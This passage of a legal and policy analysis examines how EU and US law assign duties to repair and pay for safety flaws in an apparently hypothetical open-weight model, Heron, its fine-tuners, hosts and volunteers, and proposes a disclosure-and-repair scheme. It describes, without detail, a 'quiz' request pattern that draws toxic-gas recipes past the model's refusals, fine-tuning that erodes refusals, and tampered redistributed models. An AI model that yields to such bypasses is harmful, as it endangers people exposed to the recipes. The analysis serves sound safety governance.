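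The Act's preamble also refers to "software and data that are openly shared", which suggests that software and data are different things. If a model's weights are data rather than software, someone who publishes only the weights has not supplied a product, and the Act doesn't apply to them.

This seems the better reading, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it. The draft's explanation of computer code doesn't mention weights. Orrick says the Commission may publish separate guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act. None of this guidance is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

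Whether weights count as computer code matters less once they are part of a program. An app that runs Heron on a pupil's phone is a product, and its manufacturer must assess the security of the whole app, including the model. The Act's article on high-risk AI systems implies that a product can contain AI. Model repositories can also include ordinary scripts, which are computer code under any interpretation.

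The Act may also not cover every safety flaw, because it is about cybersecurity. A flaw that let one pupil read another's conversations would clearly be a vulnerability, but one that led the model to produce a recipe for toxic gas might not be, although EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to people who don't use the system. NVIDIA's argument that a tricked model is still computing correctly could well come up again in court.

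### Components, fixes and support from December 2027

If the Act does cover the homework firm's app, Article 13(5) will require the firm to take care in choosing components that other people made, including free ones, from 11 December 2027. The preamble suggests four checks. The firm could look for the CE mark, which is a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets EU rules. It could see whether the component gets regular security updates, look it up in vulnerability databases, or run extra tests.

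Heron wouldn't have a CE mark if its developer gave it away without making money from it, and the databases probably wouldn't mention its refusals. The firm could then rely only on the developer's record of updates and on its own tests, such as the 200 requests it has already tried.

Under Article 13(6) of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and address it in its own product. If the manufacturer writes a fix, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainer. Debian's volunteers already do much of this by custom. But about half of the manufacturers in the Linux Foundation's survey said they usually wait for the component's own project to release a fix, which may soon not be enough to meet their legal obligations.

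Manufacturers will also have to set a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must tell buyers the month and year support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later. Debian's three years of support and two of LTS add up to five, but the two years suggested earlier for Heron would be too short for a product that people are likely to use for longer.

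The firm could still support only its current version. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide, manufacturers may fix only the latest version if users can move to it free of charge and without other costs.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer too. Their duties cover the part they changed, or the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A change is substantial if it alters the product's purpose or adds a security risk that the original manufacturer hadn't considered, regardless of how much code is involved. Security fixes normally don't count as substantial changes.

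Turning a general assistant into a homework helper changes its purpose. Fine-tuning can also change every weight slightly, so the firm would have trouble identifying a part it hadn't changed. Heron's developer would be in a better position, since the draft guidance gives an example in which a company that licenses source code to a customer is responsible for the code it wrote but not for the customer's later changes.

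### Free software, stewards and hosts

Free and open-source software is exempt from the rules for manufacturers if its maker doesn't make money from it. For the software to qualify, the maker must share its source code publicly, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A model under the common open-source Apache licence meets the licence condition. Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't, because it forbids some uses and requires the very largest companies to ask for permission. Nobody has established what counts as a model's source code.

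A developer that doesn't charge for its software can still lose this exemption, for example by using the software to sell another service. Orrick warns that requiring users' personal data can have the same effect unless the developer uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer that collects email addresses before a download should therefore use them to warn people about flaws, not to advertise.

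Some companies and foundations support free software that others use commercially but don't sell it themselves. The Act calls them open-source software stewards. From December 2027 they must have a written security policy, encourage developers to handle flaws properly, cooperate with the authorities and report attacks that exploit flaws in software they help develop. They don't have to provide five years of support, and the authorities can't fine them.

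According to Orrick, a company that offers free and paid versions of the same program has a steward's duties for the free one. The same might be true of Heron's developer if it sold access to a nearly identical model. A private individual can't be a steward, so the hobbyist who gives away a merged model has no duties under the Act.

Hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself make the host a supplier. A host that supplies products commercially is a distributor. It must check for the CE mark, tell the manufacturer about flaws it learns of, and stop supplying a product if it has reason to believe the product breaks the rules. Hugging Face's free model pages probably count only as hosting. The preamble mentions hosting as one way to support a project, but a steward must support specific products, so a site with more than three million model repositories hardly qualifies as one.

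### Who pays when somebody is hurt

Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't compensate a pupil who breathed the gas. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for death, injury and damage to private property or data caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. According to the European Parliament's summary, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

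Under the 1985 directive, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It therefore covers the homework firm even if pupils only open the helper in a browser.

Whether a bare file of weights counts as a product is again less certain. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product and gives "the mere source code of software" as an example. The European Commission took this to mean that computer code by itself isn't a product for liability purposes, so weights by themselves might not be one either. But the directive defines a component as any item, tangible or not, integrated into a product. Heron could therefore be a component of the helper even if it isn't a product on its own.

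An injured pupil could sue the firm, because it sells the helper under its own name. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that the makers of defective components are liable as well, so the pupil could also sue Heron's developer if Heron's flaw made the helper defective. The pupil could claim the full amount from either company, and the two would then have to argue about how to share the cost. The firm can't avoid paying the pupil by proving that the flaw came from Heron.

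The directive doesn't apply to Heron, however, if it is free and open-source software that its developer supplied outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the defect and the software's author isn't. The firm might then have to pay alone for a flaw it didn't make. The hobbyist is also protected unless the merge becomes part of a business.

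Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it is also a manufacturer, but has a defence if the defect was in a part that the modification didn't affect. A garage that fits new brakes could use this defence if the steering fails. A fine-tuner would find it harder to use, since training may have changed all the weights that produce the faulty output. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model would at least show whether the flaw existed before fine-tuning.

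Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect probably didn't exist when they supplied the product. They lose it if the defect came from an update they controlled or from their failure to provide a necessary safety update. The directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates, but a firm that learned of the quiz flaw and left its helper running for months would risk liability for the harm. A developer that released a fix has a better defence against a user who never installed it.

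The neighbour poisoned by someone who used Heron could also sue, because the directive protects people who never used the product. The poisoner's crime wouldn't by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability. But the neighbour would have to prove that Heron was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and the developer would no doubt reply that the recipe is in chemistry books. Courts may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

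An online platform is liable only if it lets consumers buy from traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform, or someone under its control, was the supplier. Even then, it can usually avoid liability by promptly identifying either a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier. Free downloads from Hugging Face probably fall outside this rule.

Hosts do have duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. They must let people report illegal content and must consider the reports. A host that learns it is storing something illegal and doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability. These rules help against models that are themselves illegal, but they don't address flaws in legal models.

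### When the new liability rules begin

The directive works through national laws, which EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. The country's old law still applies, although its courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Anyone bringing a claim in early 2027 will therefore need to check the national law first.

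Older products remain under the old rules unless a later update or other change substantially modifies them. The date someone downloads a model may not matter. Under the draft guidance for the Cyber Resilience Act, every copy of a software version counts as reaching the market on the day its maker first offers that version. If courts apply the same reasoning to liability, a version of Heron from early 2026 would stay under the old rules even for someone who downloads it in 2027. A homework helper released in January 2027 would come under the new rules.

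DataGuidance, a legal research service, points out that an AI system's continuous learning can also count as a substantial modification. If the firm let its helper keep training on pupils' questions, the helper could become a new product under the law even if nobody announced a new version.

### The AI Act's one-third rule

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations (individual additions or multiplications).

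Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two produce the prediction and about four work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose that Heron has 8 billion weights and that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

so Heron is a general-purpose model. Its developer would ordinarily have to keep technical documentation, give useful information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

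Open-source developers don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative if they publish the weights and don't charge for the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. So if Heron qualifies, its developer has no duty under these rules to tell the homework firm about the quiz flaw or to repair it.

The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as Heron's, and it can add other models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded that threshold in 2024, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, even if anyone can download the weights. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.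 For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

A fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the original model's training computation. For Heron, that would be 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If the homework firm trains Heron on 100 million tokens, perhaps 75 million English words, it uses

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

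This is one part in 150,000 of the original training and one part in 50,000 of the threshold. To cross the threshold, the firm would have to train Heron on 5 trillion tokens, which no three-person firm will do.

Fine-tuning far below the threshold can damage a model's refusals. In the experiment described earlier, 100 harmless examples were enough. If each had 500 tokens, training Heron on them would take about one part in 300 million of the computation used in its original training. The threshold measures how much computation a change took, while the Cyber Resilience Act's test of substantial modification depends on how the change affects risk.

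Even a fine-tuner who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification and its training data. The hobbyist's merge needs hardly any training, so it falls far below the threshold, as does a quantised copy. Hosts don't become providers just by storing a model, because under the Commission's guidelines the provider is still the company that developed and uploaded it.

These guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

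### Selling a finished AI system

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, and these can apply to a fine-tuner no matter how little computing it used. Since August 2026, a chatbot's provider has had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, which include some used in schools. A helper that only explains algebra probably isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if the firm added a feature that marks homework and teachers used the marks to decide what a pupil should study next.

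The provider of a high-risk system must test it, monitor it after sale, report serious incidents and manage its risks for as long as people use it. If the system doesn't meet the rules, the provider must immediately correct, switch off, withdraw or recall it. This is probably the closest thing in the AI Act to a duty to repair, and it would fall on the homework firm, not on Heron's developer.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and whose manufacturer declares that it does, will also satisfy the AI Act's security requirements without separate proof.

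The AI Act mostly exempts free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. A volunteer who publishes a free tool for marking homework would need to check the exemption more carefully than one who publishes a merge of existing models, because a tool that marks homework may count as high-risk.

### American licences and the people who never signed them

In the United States, people who publish software normally disclaim responsibility for it in the licence. The Apache licence, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, supplies the work "as is", without warranties, and rules out most claims for damages as far as the law allows. Meta's Llama licence also requires anyone who uses the model to protect Meta from claims that others bring over that use, so a fine-tuner could end up paying Meta's costs as well as its own.

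These terms work best between businesses. A court may refuse to enforce a limit on damages when a consumer product injures somebody. The poisoned neighbour never accepted Heron's licence and could still sue under tort law, which covers harm between people who have no contract. Tort law differs by state, so the outcome can vary.

When a product with several makers causes harm, many courts follow the component-parts rule. Under a widely used statement of the rule, a component's supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and this made the product defective.

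If a court treated Heron as a product, the quiz flaw would fit the first situation, because it existed before the firm changed the model. Heron's developer would be liable for the flaw the firm introduced only if the developer had helped substantially with the fine-tuning, and answering a few technical questions probably wouldn't be enough.

Courts haven't settled whether AI models are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim continue against Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court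 ruled on either point.

### State laws and proposals in Congress

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers Heron's developer and the homework firm, and it would cover the hobbyist too, since the law has no exception for volunteers. A host that only stores the files probably isn't covered, unlike one that runs the model.

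AB 316 doesn't create new liability. The plaintiff still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that somebody else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The firm could therefore blame Heron's developer, but not the helper.

Another California law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, over a hundred times as many as Heron's took.

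Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, generally stops people from suing websites as the publisher of other people's content. It might protect a host that stores a flawed model. It is less likely to protect a company that runs the model, because the model's answers aren't simply another person's content.

Two bills in Congress take opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. It would let people sue developers for defective design or missing warnings, and would limit developers' ability to avoid this liability by contract. A company that substantially modified a system it deployed could be liable as a developer. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over tools that professionals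 use, if the developers published certain information about their models. Either bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by early January 2027.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws by itself, and it has little effect on ordinary tort law, which would govern most of a case about Heron.

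### Duties by party

| Law, and its state on 5 December 2026 | Base developer | Fine-tuner | Host | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting in force; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | If it supplies a covered product: report attacks now; later, fix flaws and support the product, normally for five years. A steward has lighter duties | The same for its own product; later, also check components, report their flaws upstream and share fixes | None for hosting alone; a distributor must check products and pass on reports of flaws | None if the work is free and non-commercial |
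| Product Liability Directive: for products first supplied after 9 December 2026, through national law | Pay for harm from a defective model or component, unless it is free software supplied non-commercially | Pay for harm from its product, including inherited flaws | Usually none for free downloads | None outside commercial activity |
| AI Act, general-purpose models: in force, with fines since August 2026 | Copyright policy and training summary; documentation unless open-source; risk reduction and incident reports if the risk is systemic | None below one third of the original computation; above it, document the change | None for storing another developer's model | None below the same threshold |
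| AI Act, finished systems: chatbot notice in force; high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if it also supplies a system | Tell users it is AI; later, monitor and correct high-risk systems | Only if it also supplies a system | Mostly exempt, unless the system is high-risk or a chatbot |
| US tort law and AB 316: in force, varying by state | Possible liability for a defect in the base model, or for a large part in integrating it | Possible liability for the finished product; in California, can't blame the AI's autonomy | Possible Section 230 defence for storing files | No general exemption, though the licence may limit some claims |

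## Dividing the duties among base developer, fine-tuner and host

Under these laws, some companies have to report attacks, repair their own products or compensate injured people, but nobody has to make sure a repair to Heron gets into its 4,000 derivatives. Before giving anyone that job, it makes sense to ask whether they can find the flaw, repair it, and reach the people who use the model.

### Who can find, repair and reach

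*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes dividing responsibility in a supply chain according to each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The three tests here deliberately leave out contribution because Debian didn't cause most of the flaws it repairs, and a fine-tuner who did cause one may have stopped answering messages. Contribution matters more when deciding who should pay for the harm.

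Debian usually passes all three tests by itself. Its volunteers read the code to see whether a flaw is there, its maintainers backport the fix, and apt delivers it. Someone still has to tell Debian about a flaw in time, as Copy Fail showed, but after that its users don't have to wait for anyone else. With Heron, these abilities are split among different people.

| Party | Can find the flaw | Can repair it | Can reach users |
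|---|---|---|---|
| Debian, for its own packages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heron's developer | In Heron | In Heron | Only those who registered |
| Homework firm | In its helper | In its helper, but an inherited flaw may need Heron 1.1 | All its customers |
| Hobbyist | In the merge, with some effort | Perhaps | Only through the model's page |
| Host | In files it stores, if it tests them | Not normally | Uploaders, and visitors to a model's page |
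| Inference provider | In models it runs | By filtering requests or replacing the model | All its customers |

Partnership on AI points out that hosts have more control over people who upload models than over people who download them, because hosts enforce their rules through user accounts.

The work of repair may become easier to share. Han and Takahashi designed their patch for organisations that use someone else's fine-tuned model and can't repeat its safety training. Such an organisation patches the model, using the public base model as a reference, then releases or blocks it. A host or an inference provider could do this too, though the patch wouldn't help much with the quiz flaw, which Heron also has.

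### Should base developers do most of the work?

Base developers have the most money and expertise, and there are far fewer of them than fine-tuners. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) expect that governments will need to regulate base developers, but doubt this will be enough, because a fine-tuner can undo a base developer's safeguards. Fine-tuners can also make a model more capable. The paper cites research on ways of improving finished models, most of which raised test scores by more than using five times the training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

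They compare three policies, which governments could combine. One is to make base developers responsible for the risks of later modifications. A developer might have to test how dangerous its model could become after fine-tuning, leave a margin for this when judging whether the model is safe, and tell fine-tuners which changes to avoid. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what some developers already do. But the regulator couldn't act directly against a fine-tuner who made a model dangerous, and a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning forbidden to the main company. Developers might also ban modifications altogether or monitor their customers too closely. Many of the possible measures wouldn't work on open-weight models.

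Governments could instead regulate fine-tuners directly. Williams and colleagues list possible duties such as registering with an authority, updating the model's documentation, testing the modified model, restoring weakened safeguards and reporting incidents. The regulator could then intervene, and well-meaning fine-tuners would know what to do. But there are thousands of fine-tuners, and the costs would fall hardest on small companies. Some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules. There might not be enough experts to assess all the models, and a fine-tuner may know too little about the base model to recognise a risk.

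The last option is to clarify how tort law applies or publish voluntary guidance, instead of passing new rules. Tort law can deal with harms that nobody predicted, and it imposes costs only after someone has been hurt. But injured people may struggle to prove that a developer was careless, and the law changes slowly. Guidance is quick to produce and lets governments try out a rule before making it compulsory, but fine-tuners can ignore it.

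Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and having any rules for base developers cover later modifications. The guidance would ask base developers to label versions clearly, provide tests for modified models and warn fine-tuners whose changes seem to have increased the risk. It would ask fine-tuners to report incidents to the base developer, and to release a model they had doubts about only if they could make the risk acceptable. Williams and colleagues also recommend that governments monitor whether modified models cause harm, since verified cases are still scarce.

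If harms continue, a limited set of fine-tuners might need rules of their own. Williams and colleagues sketch rules that would apply only if the base model was already regulated. The fine-tuner must also have significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or have some other reason to think the risk might be unacceptable, such as a warning from the base developer. Those fine-tuners would have to register and then show that they hadn't raised the risk too far or had taken measures to reduce it.

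The word "knowingly" is a problem because a firm that never tested its model could say it didn't know. The homework firm weakened Heron's refusals by accident and found out only because it tested them. It would be better for the duty to test to begin when the base developer announces a flaw, whether or not the fine-tuner has looked for one. Williams and colleagues were mainly concerned with severe risks, and a regime for the most powerful models would probably leave Heron out.

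Base developers have to do the work that only they can do before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that they can't leave this to the licence, and points to reports that people had used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Z.AI, describe a more careful release. Z.AI let selected security companies test its GLM-5.3 model first, then offered access through its own service, and published the weights last. By October, people had nevertheless put versions without safeguards on Hugging Face.

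Tse and colleagues acknowledge that an update to an open-weight model helps only if downstream developers adopt it. Heron's developer should therefore have to find, fix and disclose flaws in Heron, but it can't reasonably promise that every derivative will be safe.

### Should whoever sells the model be responsible?

A company that sells a derivative chose the base model, knows what its customers use it for and takes their money. Heron's developer may never have imagined children using its model. *Global Cyber Policy*, from the open source security foundation OpenSSF, defends a similar division for ordinary software. It says that under the Cyber Resilience Act the manufacturer must judge whether a free component is safe enough for its product, while the component's authors owe it nothing. Authors may publish information about their security practices, but this isn't a guarantee. If the information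 is inadequate, OpenSSF wants manufacturers to contribute money or engineering work to the project rather than demand assurances from volunteers.

A fine-tuner has less information to work with than a software manufacturer, which can read a component's code and check how quickly its developers fixed earlier flaws. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had some safety information, but that information was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no details of what the developer had tested or how the model had failed. Safety information also tends to get lost as people publish derivatives.

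*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that owning a finished system doesn't by itself make a company responsible for parts it can't control. The homework firm couldn't control how Heron's developer trained Heron, so it seems unfair to blame the firm for the quiz flaw's existence. But once someone tells the firm about the flaw, it can choose whether to keep selling the helper to schools. Its duty should start with that notice, and Heron's developer should have to give the notice in a form the firm can use.

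### Should hosts take charge?

A host may be the only organisation in contact with the makers of most derivatives. Tse and colleagues call hosting platforms the place "where oversight actually happens". Chae and colleagues suggest that hosts could restrict, hide or remove models that people repeatedly misuse, and give better placement to well-documented ones. They also propose tools that would automatically carry safety information from a base model to its derivatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removing a model a significant barrier to many casual criminals, though removal doesn't stop determined ones.

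Warnings alone seem to achieve much less. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public database had flagged for problems such as files that can run malicious code. They found 3,757 of these models, or 22.1%, in the code of at least one public project. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives and were used in more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. One small model for judging the tone of a text appeared in 449 projects. The common patterns in the code showed no sign that developers checked where a model came from.

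Their count doesn't show how many developers saw a warning, or whether they had chosen the model before anyone flagged it, and some of the code may no longer run. Still, loading a model by name doesn't display the model's page, so a warning there won't reach the person running the program. Hugging Face could display the warning in the software it makes for loading models, which many programs use.

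A host also can't tell from a model's family tree which derivatives have a flaw, and it normally can't repair them. It should be responsible for passing on news of flaws and for what it displays, but not for the quality of the three million models it hosts.

### What can anyone ask of a volunteer?

In December 2023, before the Cyber Resilience Act became law, Debian argued that volunteers should be exempt from it. *Statement about the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Norwood, 2023) described free software as a gift to society. Debian warned that people who had to get legal advice before giving such a gift might not give it, and that security would get worse if authors stopped publishing their code. It also said it could not tell which software was commercial, because it doesn't track who employs its contributors or who finances the projects it packages.

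Debian also feared that reporting flaws to the authorities would create a single collection of them that could help attackers if it leaked. It worried that developers would avoid calling a bug a security problem if the label had legal consequences. It predicted that the law would put many small firms, and probably most self-employed developers, out of business. It asked for an exemption for small businesses, or at least for people who work alone.

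The final Act gave volunteers most of what Debian wanted. The European Commission confirms that the Act leaves out free software that its developer doesn't earn money from. But a self-employed developer who sells a program still has a manufacturer's duties. The Act also kept the 24-hour warning, although small companies can't be fined for missing the deadline.

A neighbour poisoned through the use of a hobbyist's merged model is harmed just as much if the model was free. But a legal duty to repair the model would probably lead the hobbyist to delete it or publish the next one anonymously, and neither would fix it. Volunteers should only have to state whether they intend to maintain a model. Any company that sells the hobbyist's model should take on a seller's duties for it.

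### Six parties and one flaw

Suppose Heron's developer announces the quiz flaw and releases Heron 1.1 on the same day. The homework firm sells its fine-tune to schools, and the hobbyist hasn't answered messages for months. A host stores Heron, the hobbyist's merge and a quantised copy that somebody else made. An inference provider sells access to Heron.

The table gives one possible division of the work. Unless it says otherwise, deadlines run from the announcement.

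| Duty | Who acts, and by when | What counts as done | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Heron's developer, the same day | An advisory lists the affected versions and how often they fail, and explains how maintainers can get the test requests | Distribution practice; the failure rate is new |
| Finding | Firm and inference provider, within 2 days | Each has tested the exact model its customers use | Distribution practice |
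| Finding | Host, within 10 days | It has searched its tags and files for Heron's derivatives | New |
| Repairing | Heron's developer, the same day | Heron 1.1 and a separate patch are available and pass the tests | Distribution practice |
| Repairing | Firm, with a filter within 2 days and a new helper within 30 | The helper passes the quiz and plain tests and still answers harmless chemistry questions | Distribution practice |
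| Repairing | Inference provider, with a filter within 2 days and Heron 1.1 within 10 | The model it runs passes the same tests | Distribution practice |
| Repairing | Maker of the quantised copy, within 10 days | A compressed copy of Heron 1.1 passes the same tests | Distribution practice |
| Notifying | Heron's developer, 7 days beforehand | The host and companies on its private list have the details and Heron 1.1 | Distribution practice; including the host is new |
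| Notifying | Firm and inference provider, within 3 days | They have told customers the test result and what they are doing about it | Distribution practice |
| Notifying | Host, within 2 days for tagged derivatives and 10 for others | It has messaged the uploaders and put a warning on each page | New |
| Notifying | Hobbyist, when uploading the merge | The page states whether anyone maintains it | New |
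| Withdrawing | Heron's developer, the same day | The default download is Heron 1.1 | Distribution practice |
| Withdrawing | Firm and inference provider, when they miss a repair deadline | They have switched the flawed model off | New |
| Withdrawing | Host, after 21 days without a repair or a reply | The merge or quantised copy no longer appears in searches, and downloading it requires accepting a warning | New; Debian gives absent maintainers 21 days |
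| Paying for repairs | Each company, as it does the work | It has paid for its own tests and repairs | Distribution practice |
| Paying for harm | The company that served the injured person, once the claim is settled | The person has the money | New |

The maker of the quantised copy hears about the flaw on the day of the announcement, because someone who only rebuilds a model can do little with earlier notice. Ten days to compress Heron 1.1 is generous, since the work should be quick, and it is also the longest Openwall lets its members take after a flaw becomes public.

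"Passes the tests" needs a numerical threshold, such as no recipes in answer to 300 new quiz requests. This is strict, because a model that fails once in 200 requests on average would fail the test about 78% of the time. The firm could choose a longer test that allows a few failures, provided it decides on the length before starting.

The host restricts old copies without deleting them, partly because some programs depend on them and researchers may need them to study the flaw. The host should apply the same restrictions to Heron 1.0, because hiding the hobbyist's merge would achieve little if the original model remained at the top of the search results. For a more dangerous flaw, the host could stop downloads immediately.

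Distributions offer little guidance on paying for harm, since Debian disclaims nearly all liability. Under this scheme, an injured pupil could claim compensation from the homework firm, which the school already knows, without having to trace the flaw. The firm could then recover the money from Heron's developer if the developer had known about the flaw and failed to announce it on time. If the firm had received the warning and missed its own deadline, it would pay the whole amount. EU law would already let the pupil claim from either company in some cases, but the deadlines would make it easier for the companies to settle who owes what.

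### How the scheme could fail

The hobbyist may never come back. After 21 days, Debian could give a neglected package to a new maintainer, but a host shouldn't give the merge's page to the first stranger who offers to repair it. Zingg and colleagues describe attackers who tamper with a model and redistribute it as the original, and taking over a popular page would make such attacks much easier. A volunteer should publish the repaired merge under a new name, and the host can test it and then link to it from the old page.

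The homework firm could also go bankrupt. Its servers would eventually shut down, which would at least take the helper offline. Schools that depend on it could ask for a contract that gives them the weights, training data and tests if the firm closes, but they would still need someone who could use them.

Heron's developer might announce the flaw but never release Heron 1.1. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that the developer of an open-weight model may stop releasing new versions, or release them under stricter terms. The fine-tuners could pay someone to train a patch that makes the model refuse the quiz. If that failed, the homework firm would have to keep its filter or move to another base model. The developer should have to say within 30 days whether a fix is coming, so that the fine-tuners and the firm don't waste months waiting for one.

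Small developers might give up, as Debian feared. The homework firm would have to test its helper within two days of any announcement, and a popular base model could have several a month. Williams and colleagues list a minimum number of employees as one criterion for which companies to cover. That would exempt the firm, but three people can supply a homework helper to a hundred thousand children. It would be better to reduce the firm's work instead. Heron's developer could supply a program that runs the tests, and a working filter could count as a temporary repair. A firm that still can't meet the deadlines probably shouldn't sell a chatbot to schools.

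Duties are hardest to enforce when nobody can check whether they were met. Anyone can read a Debian patch, but a school can't inspect the firm's weights, and the firm has a reason to report good results. Chae and colleagues suggest independent audits and checks by hosts. An auditor could sign up as an ordinary customer and send the helper quiz requests that the firm has never seen.

An auditor can't do this for a copy on someone's laptop, and would struggle to do it for a company that uses a model only internally. Casper and colleagues also note that open-weight models often pass through several countries as people modify and redistribute them, so the person who missed a deadline may be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The scheme gives no duties to people who merely download Heron, because if a law required them to install Heron 1.1, nobody would know who had done so.
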